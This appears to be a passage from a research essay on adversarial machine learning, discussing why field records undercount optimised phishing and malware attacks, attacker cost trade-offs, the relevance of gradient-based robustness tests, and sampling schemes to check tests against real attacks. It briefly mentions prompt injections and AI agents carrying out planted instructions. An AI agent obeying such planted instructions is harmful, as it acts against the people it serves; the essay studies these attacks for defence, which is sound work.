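Field records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose phishers send 1,000 pages altered by hand and 100 pages optimised against a company's detector. If the company notices half of the first group but one in 100 of the second, its records will show 500 hand-altered pages and one optimised page. Optimised pages would then make up 9% of the attacks but 0.2% of the records.

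Nobody knows how often attacks are detected. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and concluded in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers were spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers could not use them.

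A recorded attack may not show how the attacker made it. The same altered logo could come from a gradient-based method, a random search or manual editing. Apruzzese and colleagues call proving that no attacker uses gradients a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for an impossible proof, and they ask for research on the forensics of adversarial examples. A small sample can also miss optimised attacks. If 3% of a company's evasive pages were optimised, and experts could always recognise them, a random sample of 100 pages would have about a 5% chance of containing none.

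Searches for known patterns have a similar weakness, because they are most likely to miss the injections that differ most from earlier ones. Google also excluded social media from its search, leaving it for a separate study.

Even a complete record of past attacks would be an uncertain guide to future ones, because attackers choose their methods partly by cost. If an attempt costs c and works with probability p, the attacker pays c/p per success on average. Suppose a page altered by hand costs £1 and gets through 10% of the time, while an optimised page costs £40 and gets through 80% of the time. A success then costs £10 by hand and £50 by optimisation, so phishers alter pages by hand. They would switch to optimised pages if a better detector cut the success rate of hand-altered pages to 1%, raising their cost to £100 per success, or if automation cut the cost of an optimised page to £4,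 which is £5 per success.

Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes phishing kits that already vary layouts, backgrounds, logos and colours automatically to avoid visual matching. This takes no gradients, but it lets attackers make many attempts with little effort. The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues quotes Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious marks in common, not optimising an adversarial example. If he is right, cheaper software development could change attackers' methods more than a better attack algorithm would.

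### Irrelevant tests or early warnings

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based tests are irrelevant to the real security of network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in. An outsider can't see the model's gradients, and these systems aren't designed to take queries from outsiders. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper therefore concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks are not worthwhile in this field.

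Attackers who can query a model may also do worse than published results suggest. Papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against image classifiers on real cloud services. The paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier evaluations.

The opposite view is that a gradient is only a quick way to find errors that exist anyway. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used a version of GCG, a gradient-based attack, against a deployed malware detector. It accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best one at each step. The gradient-based test would then show what a patient attacker might eventually find.

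In the ImageNet-UA experiments, a gradient-based search found far more errors than 1,000 random tries per picture did. Many errors that gradient-based search finds easily may therefore be out of reach for an attacker who has to guess. These errors are most serious for models whose weights are public and for systems that allow unlimited queries.

A company deciding what to fix this month has good reason to start with the simple tricks in its own records. It has more reason to care about errors that only an optimiser has found so far when it is choosing a design that it can't easily replace. Neither case justifies confining the search to a norm ball, because a phisher who took up automated optimisation could still change the logo, layout and wording as much as victims would tolerate. Gradient-based tests of those changes would give a better idea of what phishers might do next than a test limited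 to pixel changes of 8/255.

### Records for checking a test against later attacks

To find out whether a robustness score predicts resistance to real attacks, a company would have to record the score before the attacks happen. It would need to keep a copy of each model it deploys, along with the date, the perturbations the test allowed and the result. It would also need to check for errors among the inputs the model confidently accepted, which don't go to analysts for review.

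A company could estimate how many attacks succeed by reviewing a random sample of the inputs its model accepted, but successful attacks may be so rare that reviewers would find hardly any. It could instead check one in ten of the inputs on which the model had low confidence and one in 1,000 of those it accepted with high confidence. To correct for the uneven sampling, each attack found in the second group would count as about 1,000. Reviewers would need to judge the inputs without seeing the model's decision.

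The records should also include each account's earlier attempts. A long series of slightly different inputs suggests an automated search, while a single altered page suggests a trick that the attacker already knew. For phishing, the company would record whether anyone entered a password, and for an AI agent, whether the agent carried out the planted instruction.

One model gives only one comparison between a test score and later losses. A company could run several detectors at once and assign incoming pages to them at random, so that all of them faced the same attackers. If the detectors with higher robust accuracy let fewer harmful pages through over the following year, that would be evidence that robust accuracy predicts performance against real attackers. Each detector would have to receive an equal share of the pages, because attackers might adapt to whichever one handled the most.

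Researchers could try a less expensive version with old data by taking detectors from a given date, running a small-perturbation test on each, and checking whether the scores predicted how many later phishing pages each one missed. Ji and colleagues' published collection covers 25 months and is a reasonable place to start. But seven detectors are too few for a reliable correlation, and the phishers in that collection were targeting other systems, if they were trying to evade a model at all.
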